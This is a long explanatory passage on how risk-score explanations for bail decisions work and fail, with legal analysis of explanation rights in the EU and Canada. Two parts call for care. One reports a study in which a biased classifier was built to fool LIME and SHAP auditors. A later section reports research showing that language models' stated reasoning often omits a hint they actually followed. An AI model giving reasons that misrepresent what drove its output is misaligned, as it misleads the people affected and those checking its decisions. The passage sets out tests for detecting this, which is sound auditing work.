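SHAP uses the same altered copies but divides the result among the factors using a rule from game theory. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) based it on Shapley values, which divide a team's winnings among players who contributed different amounts. Here the winnings are the 51.5 percentage points between R.'s estimate of 63.4 percent and the 11.9 percent estimate for someone with none of R.'s three factors.

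The difficulty is that a factor's effect on the percentage depends on what is already there. Adding the missed date first raises the estimate by 7.9 points. Adding it after age raises it by 12.8, after the arrests by 13.5, and after both by 14.7. The three factors can go in six different orders. The missed date comes first in two of them, last in two, and in the middle in the other two, so its average is

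(7.9 + 7.9 + 12.8 + 13.5 + 14.7 + 14.7) / 6 = 11.9 points.

The same calculation gives 21.4 points for the arrests and 18.2 for age. The general formula for factor i, where n is the number of factors, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of factors other than i. |S| is the number of factors in the group, and the first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which the factors in S, and no others, come before i.

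Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy all three of the following conditions. The contributions must add up exactly to the output, and a missing factor must contribute zero. If the model changes so that a factor has at least as much effect as before, whatever the other factors are, its contribution must not fall. The SHAP contributions for R. meet the first condition by adding up to 51.5, while LIME's total 56.

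### The baseline can change the main reason

Every SHAP explanation compares the person with a baseline. The proof doesn't determine which baseline to use, and in R.'s case that choice changes the main reason.

The arithmetic is simpler in log-odds, because R.'s tool only adds and the order of the factors no longer matters. Each factor contributes its weight times the difference between R.'s value and the baseline value. The baseline could be a person with zero on every factor, or it could be the county's average defendant, calculated from a population in which 30 percent are under 23, 20 percent have missed a court date, 60 percent are in work and the average number of prior arrests is 1.5.

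| Factor | Compared with zero on everything | Compared with the average defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Prior arrests | 0.35 × 3 = **1.05** | 0.35 × (3 − 1.5) = 0.525 |
| Under 23 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = **0.63** |
| Missed court date | 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 | 0.6 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.48 |
| No job | −0.5 × (0 − 0) = 0 | −0.5 × (0 − 0.6) = 0.30 |
| Baseline | −2.0 | −1.385 |
| R.'s log-odds | 0.55 | 0.55 |

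Both columns are correct. An official using the first would tell R. that the main reason was three prior arrests, and one using the second would say it was R.'s age. R.'s lack of a job adds nothing in the first column because the person in the comparison doesn't have a job either. R. might easily conclude that getting a job wouldn't help, although it would cut the estimate from 63 to 51 percent.

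The scale of an explanation's numbers also matters. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains in its discussion of LIME that an additive model fits more naturally to log-odds, but that its numbers are then further removed from the probability people see. If R. reads "age: 0.63" beside "risk: 63%", R. could reasonably think age accounts for the whole score.

### Searching for counterfactuals

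A counterfactual explanation avoids contributions altogether and states which different inputs would have changed the output. Wachter and colleagues recommend looking for the smallest change that works. They search for an altered person x′ using

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part measures how far the model's output for x′ is from the desired output y′, and the second measures how far x′ is from the real person x. A computer finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ to give the first part more weight and repeats the search until the output is close enough to y′. Starting from several random points may produce several different answers.

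For R., the official can simply try the changes one at a time:

| Change to R.'s entries | Estimate | "High risk" label |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 23 | 41% | Removed |
| Two fewer arrests | 46% | Removed |
| No missed court date | 49% | Removed |
| In work | 51% | Stays |
| One fewer arrest | 55% | Stays |

The "smallest" of the first three changes depends on how d measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the factor's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ on it, and adding up the results. That works for income or exam marks. But when most defendants have the same answer to a yes-or-no entry, its deviation is zero and the division is impossible. Three of R.'s four entries are like this, so someone has to decide how large a two-year change in age is compared with a court date.

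Wachter and colleagues also showed that a search for counterfactuals can produce nonsense. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With a poorly chosen distance measure, one counterfactual required an earlier grade average of minus 1.6. When they restricted race to the two values in the data, the counterfactuals for Black students included changing their race to white, which was good evidence that the network used race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that the model ignores it. Similarly, R. can be told truthfully that the label would disappear without the missed date, but that doesn't show whether age counted.

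*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) warns that having several valid counterfactuals creates opportunities for manipulation. An official can therefore cite whichever true cause sounds best in court.

### Methods that disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 21 of the 25 data scientists interviewed said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They mostly cared whether two explanations had the same top factors, in the same order and with the same direction of effect, so Krishna and colleagues built a measure of each. For example, R.'s two SHAP explanations list the same four factors, but only the missed date and the lack of a job have the same rank in both, so the rank agreement is 2/4, or 0.5.

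Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on models for tables, text and images. One model was a neural network trained to reproduce the high and low COMPAS labels of 4,937 defendants from seven facts about each. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the factors in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was similar or stronger for the neural network compared with a plain regression. It was much worse for news text, but LIME and SHAP agreed well on images, so the problem varies a lot with the type of data.

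Another 25 researchers and data scientists saw pairs of explanations from the COMPAS network and judged that 68 percent of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed. Krishna and colleagues picked the pairs to show different levels of agreement, so this isn't an estimate of how often methods disagree in practice. The responses about resolving disagreements are more worrying, because 86 percent of them described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or amounted to not knowing what to do.

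Some of this disagreement may be harmless. R.'s two explanations differ because they answer different questions, and neither is wrong. But a defendant who receives only one can't know that another method would have named a different main reason.

A single method can also give inconsistent explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports tests in which grouping one continuous factor, such as age, into bands changed the explanations even though the classifier stayed the same. In 45 to 94 percent of cases, the SHAP values changed a lot but the predicted class did not. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when repeated. Ribeiro and colleagues had described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, so an official should test its consistency rather than assume it.

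A model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its explanations are reliable. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested LIME, SHAP and a third method on 32 datasets. Explanation quality seemed to depend mainly on how complex the data were and how the factors were distributed, and it did not always rise with the model's performance.

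### Explanations that hide a biased model

All these failures can happen without anyone intending to mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues tested whether a dishonest developer could control the explanation. Using ProPublica's records of 6,172 Broward County defendants, they started with a model that labelled people high risk solely because they were African American. They then built a version that made the same predictions for real defendants but did not use race when it classified the artificial copies that LIME and SHAP create.

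Before the change, race was the top factor in the explanations. Afterwards, an irrelevant factor took its place for every defendant in the test group when LIME was used, and for 84 percent when SHAP was used. The version built to fool LIME still made the same predictions as the racist model for all the real defendants, and the version built to fool SHAP did so for 91 percent of them.

This demonstration is not evidence that any supplier has done the same. But it matters for courts because a supplier may have a commercial reason to make its tool look fair, and a clean SHAP report would prove very little. According to the review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), such disguises remain possible even when everyone can see the model's predictions, if auditors rely on post-hoc explanations and can't inspect the model itself.

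An explanation can also make a model look more biased than it is. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, criticises part of ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. The reporters fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores, with race as one of its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal record are correlated with race in these data, so a model that uses only age and criminal record could produce the same pattern. This criticism doesn't affect ProPublica's separate finding that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often, which came from comparing the scores with later arrests.

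### Can an approximation be faithful enough?

Rudin thinks better methods can't fix the basic problem with post-hoc explanations. If an explanation matched the black box for every possible person, it could replace the black box. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and a defendant can't tell whether it is wrong for them.

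Ribeiro and colleagues accept most of this. They say an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, and they aim only for one that is accurate for a particular person and people similar to them. R. doesn't need to know how the tool treats a 50-year-old with no record, and LIME's imitation was accurate to about a point for R. The official could have checked that by running the tool again. Rudin's argument means that someone has to test the explanation for the person who receives it, but it doesn't follow that every explanation of a black box is untrustworthy.

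There is now also a mathematical proof of the limit. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that four things can't all be true together: the task is complex, the AI performs well, the explanation is interpretable, and it is completely faithful. Leaving out small terms, their inequality is

prediction error + length of a complete explanation ≥ complexity of the task

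Complexity here means the average length of the shortest computer program that turns an input into the right output. If the task is very complex, either the AI makes large errors or its full explanation is too long for anyone to read.

The proof is important for language models, whose outputs may be pages long, but it places almost no limit on explaining risk scores. "Rearrested" or "not rearrested" is about as short as an output can be, and the complete explanation of R.'s tool fits on one line. So a supplier couldn't use the proof to argue that nobody can fully explain a risk tool.

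Two other results apply directly to LIME-style and SHAP-style explanations for tabular data. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves that SHAP values and counterfactuals generally don't narrow down how a model might treat other inputs if the model could be arbitrarily complex. They do if the recipient already knows that the model is simple, for instance that it is a decision tree with only a few levels.

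Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, reached a similar conclusion about inferring the effect of small changes to one factor. For models as flexible as an ordinary neural network, they constructed pairs of models that give the factor the same SHAP value but respond in opposite ways when it increases. Someone who sees only the SHAP value can't be sure of predicting which way the output will move better than by random guessing. The team also trained ten networks for each dataset and explained each network's output on 20 examples. SHAP was close to random guessing about which direction of change would raise the output. Simpler methods, including LIME, could do better on tabular data, though none did on images.

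Linear models are an exception. R.'s tool is linear in log-odds, so its SHAP values were correct and easy to use. An official with a sealed tool doesn't know whether it is linear, and if the supplier were willing to confirm that it is, the county could ask for the five weights instead.

Bilodeau and colleagues found that asking a specific question and running the model many times can work better than many explanation methods. For R.'s tool, five runs would nearly be enough to recover the formula. Someone with zero on every factor scores 12 percent, and the same person aged under 23 scores 25 percent. In log-odds, the difference is about 0.9, which is the weight for youth. Three more runs would give the other weights approximately, and a sixth, using R.'s own entries, would test whether the weights can simply be added. This wouldn't work with a large neural network, but the official could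 still test how a particular change affects R.'s own score.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

A language model can produce reasons as well as an answer. Suppose one summarises R.'s file and recommends detention "because of the missed court date". The model generated that reason in the same way as the rest of its text, and it may not match what drove the recommendation. The same is true of the step-by-step "chain of thought" that many models write before answering.

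Researchers often test whether a model's explanation is true by planting a hint. They ask a question with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews 2025 tests by Chen and colleagues in which models trained to reason step by step mentioned relying on the hint less than 20 percent of the time. In R.'s case, the hint might be a note in the file that the arresting officer wants R. held. The model could follow the note and then write a convincing paragraph about court attendance without mentioning it.

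*Lie to Me* (2026) describes other tests, in which researchers cut the model's reasoning short, insert a mistake or paraphrase it, then check whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same after all of these changes, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning. The paper also describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason, though the comparison used only hints that encouraged the model to please the user.

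The results vary with the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites 2025 studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to get the answer. This gives some reason to trust the written reasoning behind a long calculation, but much less for a bail recommendation, which a model could probably produce without writing out any reasoning. Most of these tests don't involve detention decisions, and many used models from 2025 or earlier, so the 20 percent figure shouldn't be read as the rate for a current court product.

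The most useful test for an official, described in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026), is to change the factor cited as decisive and check whether the model's answer changes as the stated reasoning implies. If the model still recommends detention after someone deletes the missed date from R.'s file, the date wasn't decisive. The paper also suggests using this test in training to make models' stated reasons more faithful.

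Researchers can also look at a model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it calculates while producing text. They may train a small separate program, called a probe, to read a particular fact from those numbers, such as which answer the model is likely to give. This could show whether the answer was already fixed as detention before the model wrote any reasons. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites 2026 work by Boppana and colleagues, who found that models sometimes go on reasoning long after their answer is fixed.

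A probe can show that the model represents the officer's note internally, but not that the model used it. To test whether it did, researchers have to alter the internal state and see whether the recommendation changes. They also need access to the model's weights, which a court that rents a commercial model usually won't have. For now, internal inspection is more useful to developers and specialist auditors than to someone preparing for R.'s hearing.

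### Checking an explanation before anyone relies on it

**Rerunning the case.** The official should first check the entries against the records, because a faithful explanation doesn't help if the entries are wrong. Rudin calculates that if clerks make mistakes in 1 percent of entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain at least one mistake, because each survey has 130 or more factors. The official should then rerun the same version of the model. R. should get 63 percent each time, and the main factors should stay the same. If LIME names age in six runs out of ten and arrests in the other four, nobody should tell R. that either was "the" reason. The official should also run language models repeatedly, because their answers can vary. Wachter and colleagues recommend either generating counterfactuals when the decision is made or keeping a copy of the model, since a later version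 may give a different result.

An official can test an explanation by changing the factor it cites and leaving everything else alone. If the explanation for R.'s label is the missed date, removing that date lowers R.'s estimate to 49 percent and the label disappears, so the explanation passes. An explanation that cited R.'s lack of a job would fail, because with a job R. would still be at 51 percent. The official should also change a few factors that the explanation leaves out, especially age and anything closely linked to race. With zero to three arrests and three yes-or-no entries, R.'s tool has only 32 possible combinations, so someone could try them all in an hour.

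R.'s lack of a job affects the score but not the label, so the official has to test the two separately. It is also safer to include pairs of real past defendants who differ mainly in the cited factor, because a model like the one Slack and colleagues built would treat artificial copies differently from real cases.

The official should compare explanations from different methods. With the same baseline, LIME and SHAP both rank R.'s arrests first, age second and the missed date third. This agreement is mildly reassuring. The comparison could also expose some manipulation, because Slack and colleagues found that models built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP. If the rankings differ, the official should first check whether the methods used different baselines or scales. If that doesn't explain the difference, the official should give priority to the results of changing the factors directly. For a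 face match, the official should also request the explanation for the next candidate on the list. Rudin gives an example in which almost the same areas of a photograph were highlighted for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute", so the highlighting explained neither answer.

An explanation that names age or arrests as the main reason should state its baseline, meaning the defendants R. is being compared with, and whether the numbers are percentage points or log-odds. The county should choose one baseline for all defendants before it explains anyone's score. Otherwise an official could compare R. only with other defendants under 23, and R.'s age would contribute zero.

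## Writing the reasons that the affected person receives

Even with an accurate explanation of why R. scored 63 percent, the judge has to write down why R. is going to jail. Under the federal Bail Reform Act, a judge may hold someone as dangerous only if no condition of release would reasonably keep other people safe. The judge needs clear and convincing evidence for that finding and must put the facts and reasons in writing. If R.'s state has the same rule, the score supplies very little of what the judge has to write.

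### From a score to a reason for detention

The rule is about danger to other people, but the tool predicts arrests. Police never catch some dangerous people, and they arrest some people who have endangered nobody. Police arrest 63 of every 100 people with R.'s entries again within a year. Suppose they arrest only 6 of those 63 for violence.

The period may also be wrong. If R.'s trial is four months away, the judge needs a four-month figure. The chance of going a year without an arrest is about 0.37. If the risk is steady, the chance of going four months without one is the cube root of that, or about 0.72. Police would arrest about 28 of the 100 before trial, about 3 of them for violence. "63 percent" and "3 percent" could both be accurate figures for R., so the judge has to write down what the figure measures.

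It is also hard to justify a decision about one person with a figure about a group. Of 100 people with R.'s entries, police would not rearrest about 37, and the score doesn't show whether R. is one of them. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a similar problem in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 have paid. A spectator picked at random is slightly more likely than not to have sneaked in, yet few people think the organisers should win a lawsuit against that spectator on this evidence alone, because it counts just as much against the 499 who paid.

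The comparison is inexact because a ticket stub might show what a spectator did, whereas nobody can produce evidence of what R. will do next year. Any judge who detains people for what they might do has to generalise. A judge who believes that people who threaten witnesses tend to do it again is also using a group rate, though a vaguer one. Refusing to use group rates at all would rule out preventive detention, which the law permits, although some people would welcome that result.

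The judge can check whether the group fits R. Suppose 30 of the 100 people with the same entries as R. have a relative who will give them a room. Police rearrest 12 of those 30, or 40 percent, and 51 of the other 70, or 73 percent. The tool gives all of them 63 percent because it has no entry for housing. If R.'s aunt has offered a room, 63 percent is too high for R., even though the tool is well calibrated. A county will rarely have figures for the smaller group, so the judge may only be able to write that R.'s risk is probably lower than the score and explain why.

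The judge also needs a reason for thinking the risk is high enough. Let D be the harm of detaining someone whom police would not have rearrested, and H the harm of releasing someone whom they do rearrest. If those are the only costs, detaining a person with probability p of rearrest does more good than harm when

p × H > (1 − p) × D, which is the same as p > D / (D + H)

The county's 50 percent threshold is right only if needless detention and a rearrest are equally bad. If needless detention is twice as bad, the threshold should be 67 percent, and R.'s estimated risk is below that.

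In a survey by Garrett and Gregory Mitchell, 61 percent of Americans thought false convictions and false acquittals equally harmful, according to Slaw's *Due Process and the Rule of Law Under Attack*. The county might cite this survey to defend equal weights, but most of the rearrests in R.'s group are much less serious than a false acquittal for a violent crime. The formula also counts no harm from jailing the other 63. The standard of proof doesn't settle the matter either, because a judge can be quite certain that R.'s risk is 63 percent and still not know whether that is enough to justify jailing R.

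The judge must then consider whether anything short of jail would work. The tool has no entry for release conditions, so R. scores 63 percent with a curfew, with weekly reporting or with no conditions. A condition that cut R.'s odds of rearrest by 42 percent would bring the estimate down to the threshold. To find out whether supervision would do that, the judge needs a study of its effects, or at least evidence of how R. behaved under earlier conditions.

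### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what an explanation of a score must contain. The dispute was about a phone contract that cost €10 a month. A mobile operator in Austria turned down a customer, whom the court calls CK, because the company Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had rated her credit standing too low in an automated assessment.

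CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had already told her that it gave certain facts about her "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, although the operator had rejected her as unable to afford €10 a month.

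In 2019 an Austrian court found that D&B had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. D&B gave CK nothing more, and the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that she had already received enough. CK sued the authority. The Vienna court hearing her case appointed an expert, who thought D&B should disclose the data it had used, its formula, the value it gave CK on each factor and the ranges within which people got the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores D&B had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check D&B's answer. The court asked the EU's judges how much of this the GDPR required.

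The judges ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. D&B had to give it concisely and in a form she could understand. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough on its own. D&B could not refuse to explain its process because it was complex. For a score like CK's, the judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. If the assessment used to reject her differed from the one D&B had sent her, D&B also had to explain how it reached the one used to reject her.

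The judges based all this on the explanation's purpose, which is to help people in CK's position use their rights under EU law to give their point of view and contest the decision. They can't do either properly unless they understand the reasons for the decision.

The judges held that a company must give any material it says is a trade secret to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests in that case. They also held that EU law ruled out an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. They left the outcome of CK's case to the Vienna court. Other national courts facing a similar issue must follow the ruling, according to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

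### What carries over from credit to detention

R. couldn't rely on this ruling even in Vienna, for two reasons. First, the GDPR doesn't cover data that police, prosecutors and criminal courts process to deal with crime. Second, the right CK used applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, and a judge decides R.'s case. The second reason may be weaker than it looks, because the same court held in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023) that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Some bail judges may draw just as strongly on a label.

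The reasoning is still useful in a criminal court. "Actually applied" is probably the most important phrase, because it means that describing how the tool is supposed to work is not enough. If a clerk raised R.'s label by hand, or the software was running an older version of the formula, R. needs to know that.

The point about formulas is easier to misuse. The judges held that a complex formula isn't a sufficient explanation, but they didn't hold that people shouldn't see it, so a supplier who cites the ruling as a reason to withhold the formula has misread it. R. probably needs a sentence such as "without the missed court date, your score would have been 49 percent", but R.'s lawyer can make good use of the formula's five weights.

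Even that sentence explains the label without justifying the detention. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that such explanations are inadequate even for credit decisions. A borrower might learn that being 55 contributed 40 percent to a rejection, or that a 50-year-old would have got the loan, and still not know whether the lender was entitled to count age. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which the company complies formally but the customer learns nothing useful. He wants the right to an explanation to include a legal justification as well as a technical account. That reading goes further than the judges did in CK's case, but a detention order already needs a legal justification, so a court would lose little by adopting it.

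### Article 86 of the EU's AI Act

A newer European right does apply in criminal courts. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the decision's main elements from the "deployer", the body that uses the system. The right applies when the deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even when a human makes the decision, so it fits bail better than the right CK used. EU or national law can make exceptions, and the right doesn't apply where another EU law already provides it.

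Tools like R.'s are covered, since the European Commission's examples in the AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement* include systems that criminal courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, and similar tools for probation officers, prisons and police who process young suspects. But the Commission exempts software that only collects and sorts convictions and probation reports for a case file, because it treats this as preparatory work. If such software put someone else's missed court date in R.'s file, Article 86 might entitle R. to an explanation of the score but not of the mistake behind it.

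It is unclear whether Article 86 covers any system yet. The Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026, and amendments made that July didn't change this, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed only three sections of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so formally it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and one of the postponed sections contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A defendant who invoked Article 86 in December 2026 could therefore expect the argument that no system yet falls under it, and a court would have to decide whether that is right.

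The Act generally won't apply to a high-risk system already in use before the postponed rules start unless its design later changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. Someone in R.'s position in Europe who was assessed with an unchanged tool might have to wait until then.

### Police data and self-learning systems

Until then, the main EU law on the subject is Directive 2016/680, which covers personal data in policing and criminal justice. The AI Act leaves it in place. The directive bans decisions with serious adverse effects that rest solely on automated processing, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Its preamble mentions an explanation of the decision, but the binding list of what people can ask to see omits the "logic involved", the phrase CK's case depended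 on. EU data law therefore gives a person facing jail a weaker right to an explanation than someone seeking a phone contract. Member states can also restrict access to protect an investigation.

The EU's Court of Justice partly filled this gap in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), case C-817/19. The case concerned a law under which airlines send passenger data to national police units, which automatically check it for signs of terrorism or serious crime. The law requires the units to use criteria set in advance, and the court held that this excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review.

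The court also warned that it might be impossible to work out why such a program had flagged someone. Górski, citing the ruling, notes that people may therefore lose their right to an effective remedy in court. Officials don't have to show passengers the criteria at the first stage, but must help them understand how the criteria work so that they can decide whether to sue. If they sue, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the program. So must the passengers, unless state security is at risk.

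R.'s tool would pass, because its five numbers stay the same until somebody changes them. A county that let software refit the weights every night would have a problem under this reasoning, because R.'s score could rise without R. or any official doing anything. A neural network that developers train once and then freeze is harder to classify. The ban on self-learning systems may not apply, because the network doesn't change its own criteria, but finding out why it flagged someone can be just as difficult.

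### Canada's standard and an Indian objection

Canadian law puts more weight on the written reasons themselves. In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada reviewed an official's decision to cancel the citizenship certificate of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies. It described a reasonable decision as one with "justification, transparency and intelligibility". A Slaw column reports that officials also can't expect a court to uphold a decision on the basis of internal records that the person never had. The column calls this a strong hint that decisions made with black-box AI would fail, although the court had not yet ruled on AI.

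Two other requirements in *Vavilov* are at least as relevant. Where the law requires reasons, the official must use them to justify the outcome to the person affected, and it isn't enough that somebody could justify it. The more severely the decision affects that person, the more the reasons must reflect what is at stake. A parole board that refused release with the words "high risk" and kept the score sheet in its own files would probably fail both requirements. *Vavilov* governs officials and tribunals, so it applies more directly to parole and prison decisions than to a bail judge's order.

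Some people think no reasons could make a score acceptable in decisions about liberty. In November 2026, India's former chief justice DY Chandrachud said that AI must not decide bail or other questions of liberty using probability scores (Jha, *Bail can't be based on probability scores*). This was one of five tests he proposed for AI in courts. The others were human control of judicial decisions, telling litigants when a court uses AI in their case, reaching people without digital access, and keeping court data secure. He would bar from courts any tool that fails even one test.

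R.'s tool would fail however well the judge explained it. The 37 people in 100 are a good argument for this position, and so is the risk that a judge at a short hearing will consider only the precise number. But a judge who never sees a score still has to predict whether R. is dangerous, and may rely on a private estimate that nobody can check or correct. The ban would clearly help where judges treat the score as the decision. Where they already give proper reasons, it would remove a source of both error and information, and it is hard to know in advance which matters more.

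### Two notices to R.

To write R.'s notice, the judge needs facts that the tool doesn't have. Suppose police have charged R. with threatening a shop worker with a knife. A camera recorded the incident. That evening an officer told R. to keep away from the worker, but the next day R. went back and told the worker not to talk to the police. R.'s aunt has offered R. a room, but she lives next door to the shop.

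The table compares a poor notice with a better one and labels what each part of the better notice does. The labels follow *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 14 experts on AI regulation to distinguish descriptive explanations of how a system works from normative explanations of why its use is right.

| Subject | Poor notice | Better notice | What the better text does |
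|---|---|---|---|
| The score | "The risk assessment rates you as high risk." | "The court's risk tool puts you at 63 percent. Of 100 people with the same entries, police arrest about 63 again within a year, for any offence. They do not arrest the other 37." | Explains the score |
| The entries | "The court has considered your age, criminal history, employment and attendance." | "The tool used your age (21), your three earlier arrests, the hearing you missed on 12 March last year and the fact that you have no job." | Explains the score |
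| The label | Nothing | "The label starts at 50 percent. You would have been below that at age 23, with two fewer arrests, or without the missed hearing. A job would have lowered your score to 51 percent." | Explains the label |
| How the judge used the score | Nothing | "The score was one reason I did not release you without conditions. I did not use it to choose jail over supervision, because it does not measure whether supervision works." | Explains the decision |
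| The legal rule | "Detention is necessary to protect the public." | "I may hold you as dangerous only if no condition of release would reasonably keep other people safe." | Justifies the decision |
| The danger | "The court has had regard to all the circumstances." | "A camera recorded you threatening a shop worker with a knife. The next day, after an officer had told you to keep away, you went back and told the worker not to talk to the police." | Justifies the decision |
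| What counts in R.'s favour | Nothing | "Your aunt has offered you a room. The tool does not count that, and I think your risk of arrest is lower than 63 percent. But she lives next door to the shop, and nobody has offered you a room elsewhere." | Justifies the decision |
| Milder measures | "No lesser measure would suffice." | "I considered ordering you to stay away and to wear an electronic tag. You ignored the officer's warning within a day. A tag would tell police that you were near the worker, but would not stop you." | Justifies the decision |
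| What R. can do | Nothing | "If any of this is wrong, tell your lawyer, who has the tool's weights and can ask me to look at it again." | Helps R. contest the decision |

The poor notice contains nothing that R. can correct. The better notice is longer, but R. can dispute almost every line of it. For example, R. might have been in hospital on 12 March, or have a cousin across town with a spare room.

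The last column shows what each part is for, but the wording cannot prove that the judge decided for the stated reasons.

The notice doesn't justify the 50 percent threshold, because the judge didn't treat the label as a reason for jail. A judge who did would have to add a sentence explaining why the threshold should be 50 percent. If the only reason is that the software came with that setting, the judge should not rely on the label.

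Writing the notice can also change the decision. If the judge had only the score and R.'s record, without the knife and the return to the shop, the rows on danger and milder measures would be very hard to fill in. Three arrests of unknown seriousness and one missed hearing don't show that supervision would fail, so the judge should release R. on conditions. With the poor notice, nobody would have seen the problem, because its text would be the same in both cases.

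The judge has to write only four or five rows, most of them a sentence or two long. Software can fill in the first three, which contain only entries and arithmetic, and the legal rule is the same for everyone. A bail court that hears dozens of people each morning may still object that this is too much to write, but a judge who doesn't have time to write these rows for someone who may spend months in jail probably hasn't had time to think about them either.

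Better notices can't fix a bad policy. Experts interviewed by Schmude and colleagues discussed a French system that predicts welfare fraud among 13 million households and flags about 100,000 a year for investigation. They stressed that neither explaining such a system nor letting people contest its results works if the policy behind it is flawed.

### Common faults in written reasons

Boilerplate is the easiest fault to detect, because the poor notice would read just as well with another defendant's name on it. Good reasons contain at least one fact that is true of R. and not of most people with the same label, and connect it to the legal rule. Drafting software could make boilerplate harder to spot, because a language model can add R.'s details to a standard paragraph even if they played no part in the decision. According to the AI Act Service Desk, a system that finds similar past cases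 and prepares text for a judge's ruling is high-risk, because its combined outputs may influence the result. The judge should write the justification, though automating the arithmetic is fairly safe.

A list of factors can look like reasoning without explaining the decision. R. can't tell from "age, criminal history, employment and attendance" that having no job made no difference to the label, or whether attendance counted for or against release. D&B at least told CK that it weighted her data equally, but she still couldn't understand her score. To show how they weighed a factor, the judge has to write whether it counted for or against release and why something else outweighed it, as the better notice does with the aunt's room. The judge can do this without numbers, but has to mention facts in R.'s favour, which a notice written only to survive an appeal will tend to leave out.

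Reasons added afterwards are the hardest to catch, because they may be good reasons. Suppose the judge detains R. on the label alone, R. appeals, and the judge then writes about the knife. Under the sensible rule in *Vavilov*, a reviewing court should not replace a flawed basis for a decision with a better one of its own, because the person was entitled to a decision made for adequate reasons in the first place. If the knife justifies holding R., a judge can make a new order on that basis after a new hearing where R. can respond.

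Courts could also make such additions easier to detect. The judge could note a provisional decision and the main reason for it before seeing the score, then record any change after seeing it. If "release with a curfew" became "detain", R.'s notice would have to include that fact. Judges may cling to their first view, and some court software displays the score as soon as the case opens. But the method would give R. a record made at the time, which is better evidence of how the score affected the decision than a judge's recollection after an appeal has begun.

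## Disclosing enough for the defence to test the result

Even the better notice contains only the judge's account of what the tool did. To check that account, R.'s lawyer needs records that the court, the county or the supplier holds. In a criminal case, the defence gets most such material through discovery, in which the prosecution hands it over before trial. American courts have considered this kind of disclosure mainly in cases about DNA software and face recognition, and New Jersey's courts have gone into the most detail.

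### What the defence needs and why

R.'s tool is so simple that the whole request would fit on one page. The lawyer should first ask for the tool's name and version. Suppose the developer cut the weight for youth from 0.9 to 0.3 in a second version, but the court's computer still runs the first. R. scores 63 percent on the first version and 49 percent on the second. A lawyer who redid the sum with the latest published weights would get 49 percent and wouldn't know why it differed from the court's figure.

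The lawyer also needs the entries exactly as the clerk typed them, the percentage as well as the label, and figures on how often the tool is wrong in this county. The lawyer needs to know about the choices people made too, because a clerk may have corrected an entry and scored R. a second time, or raised the label by hand.

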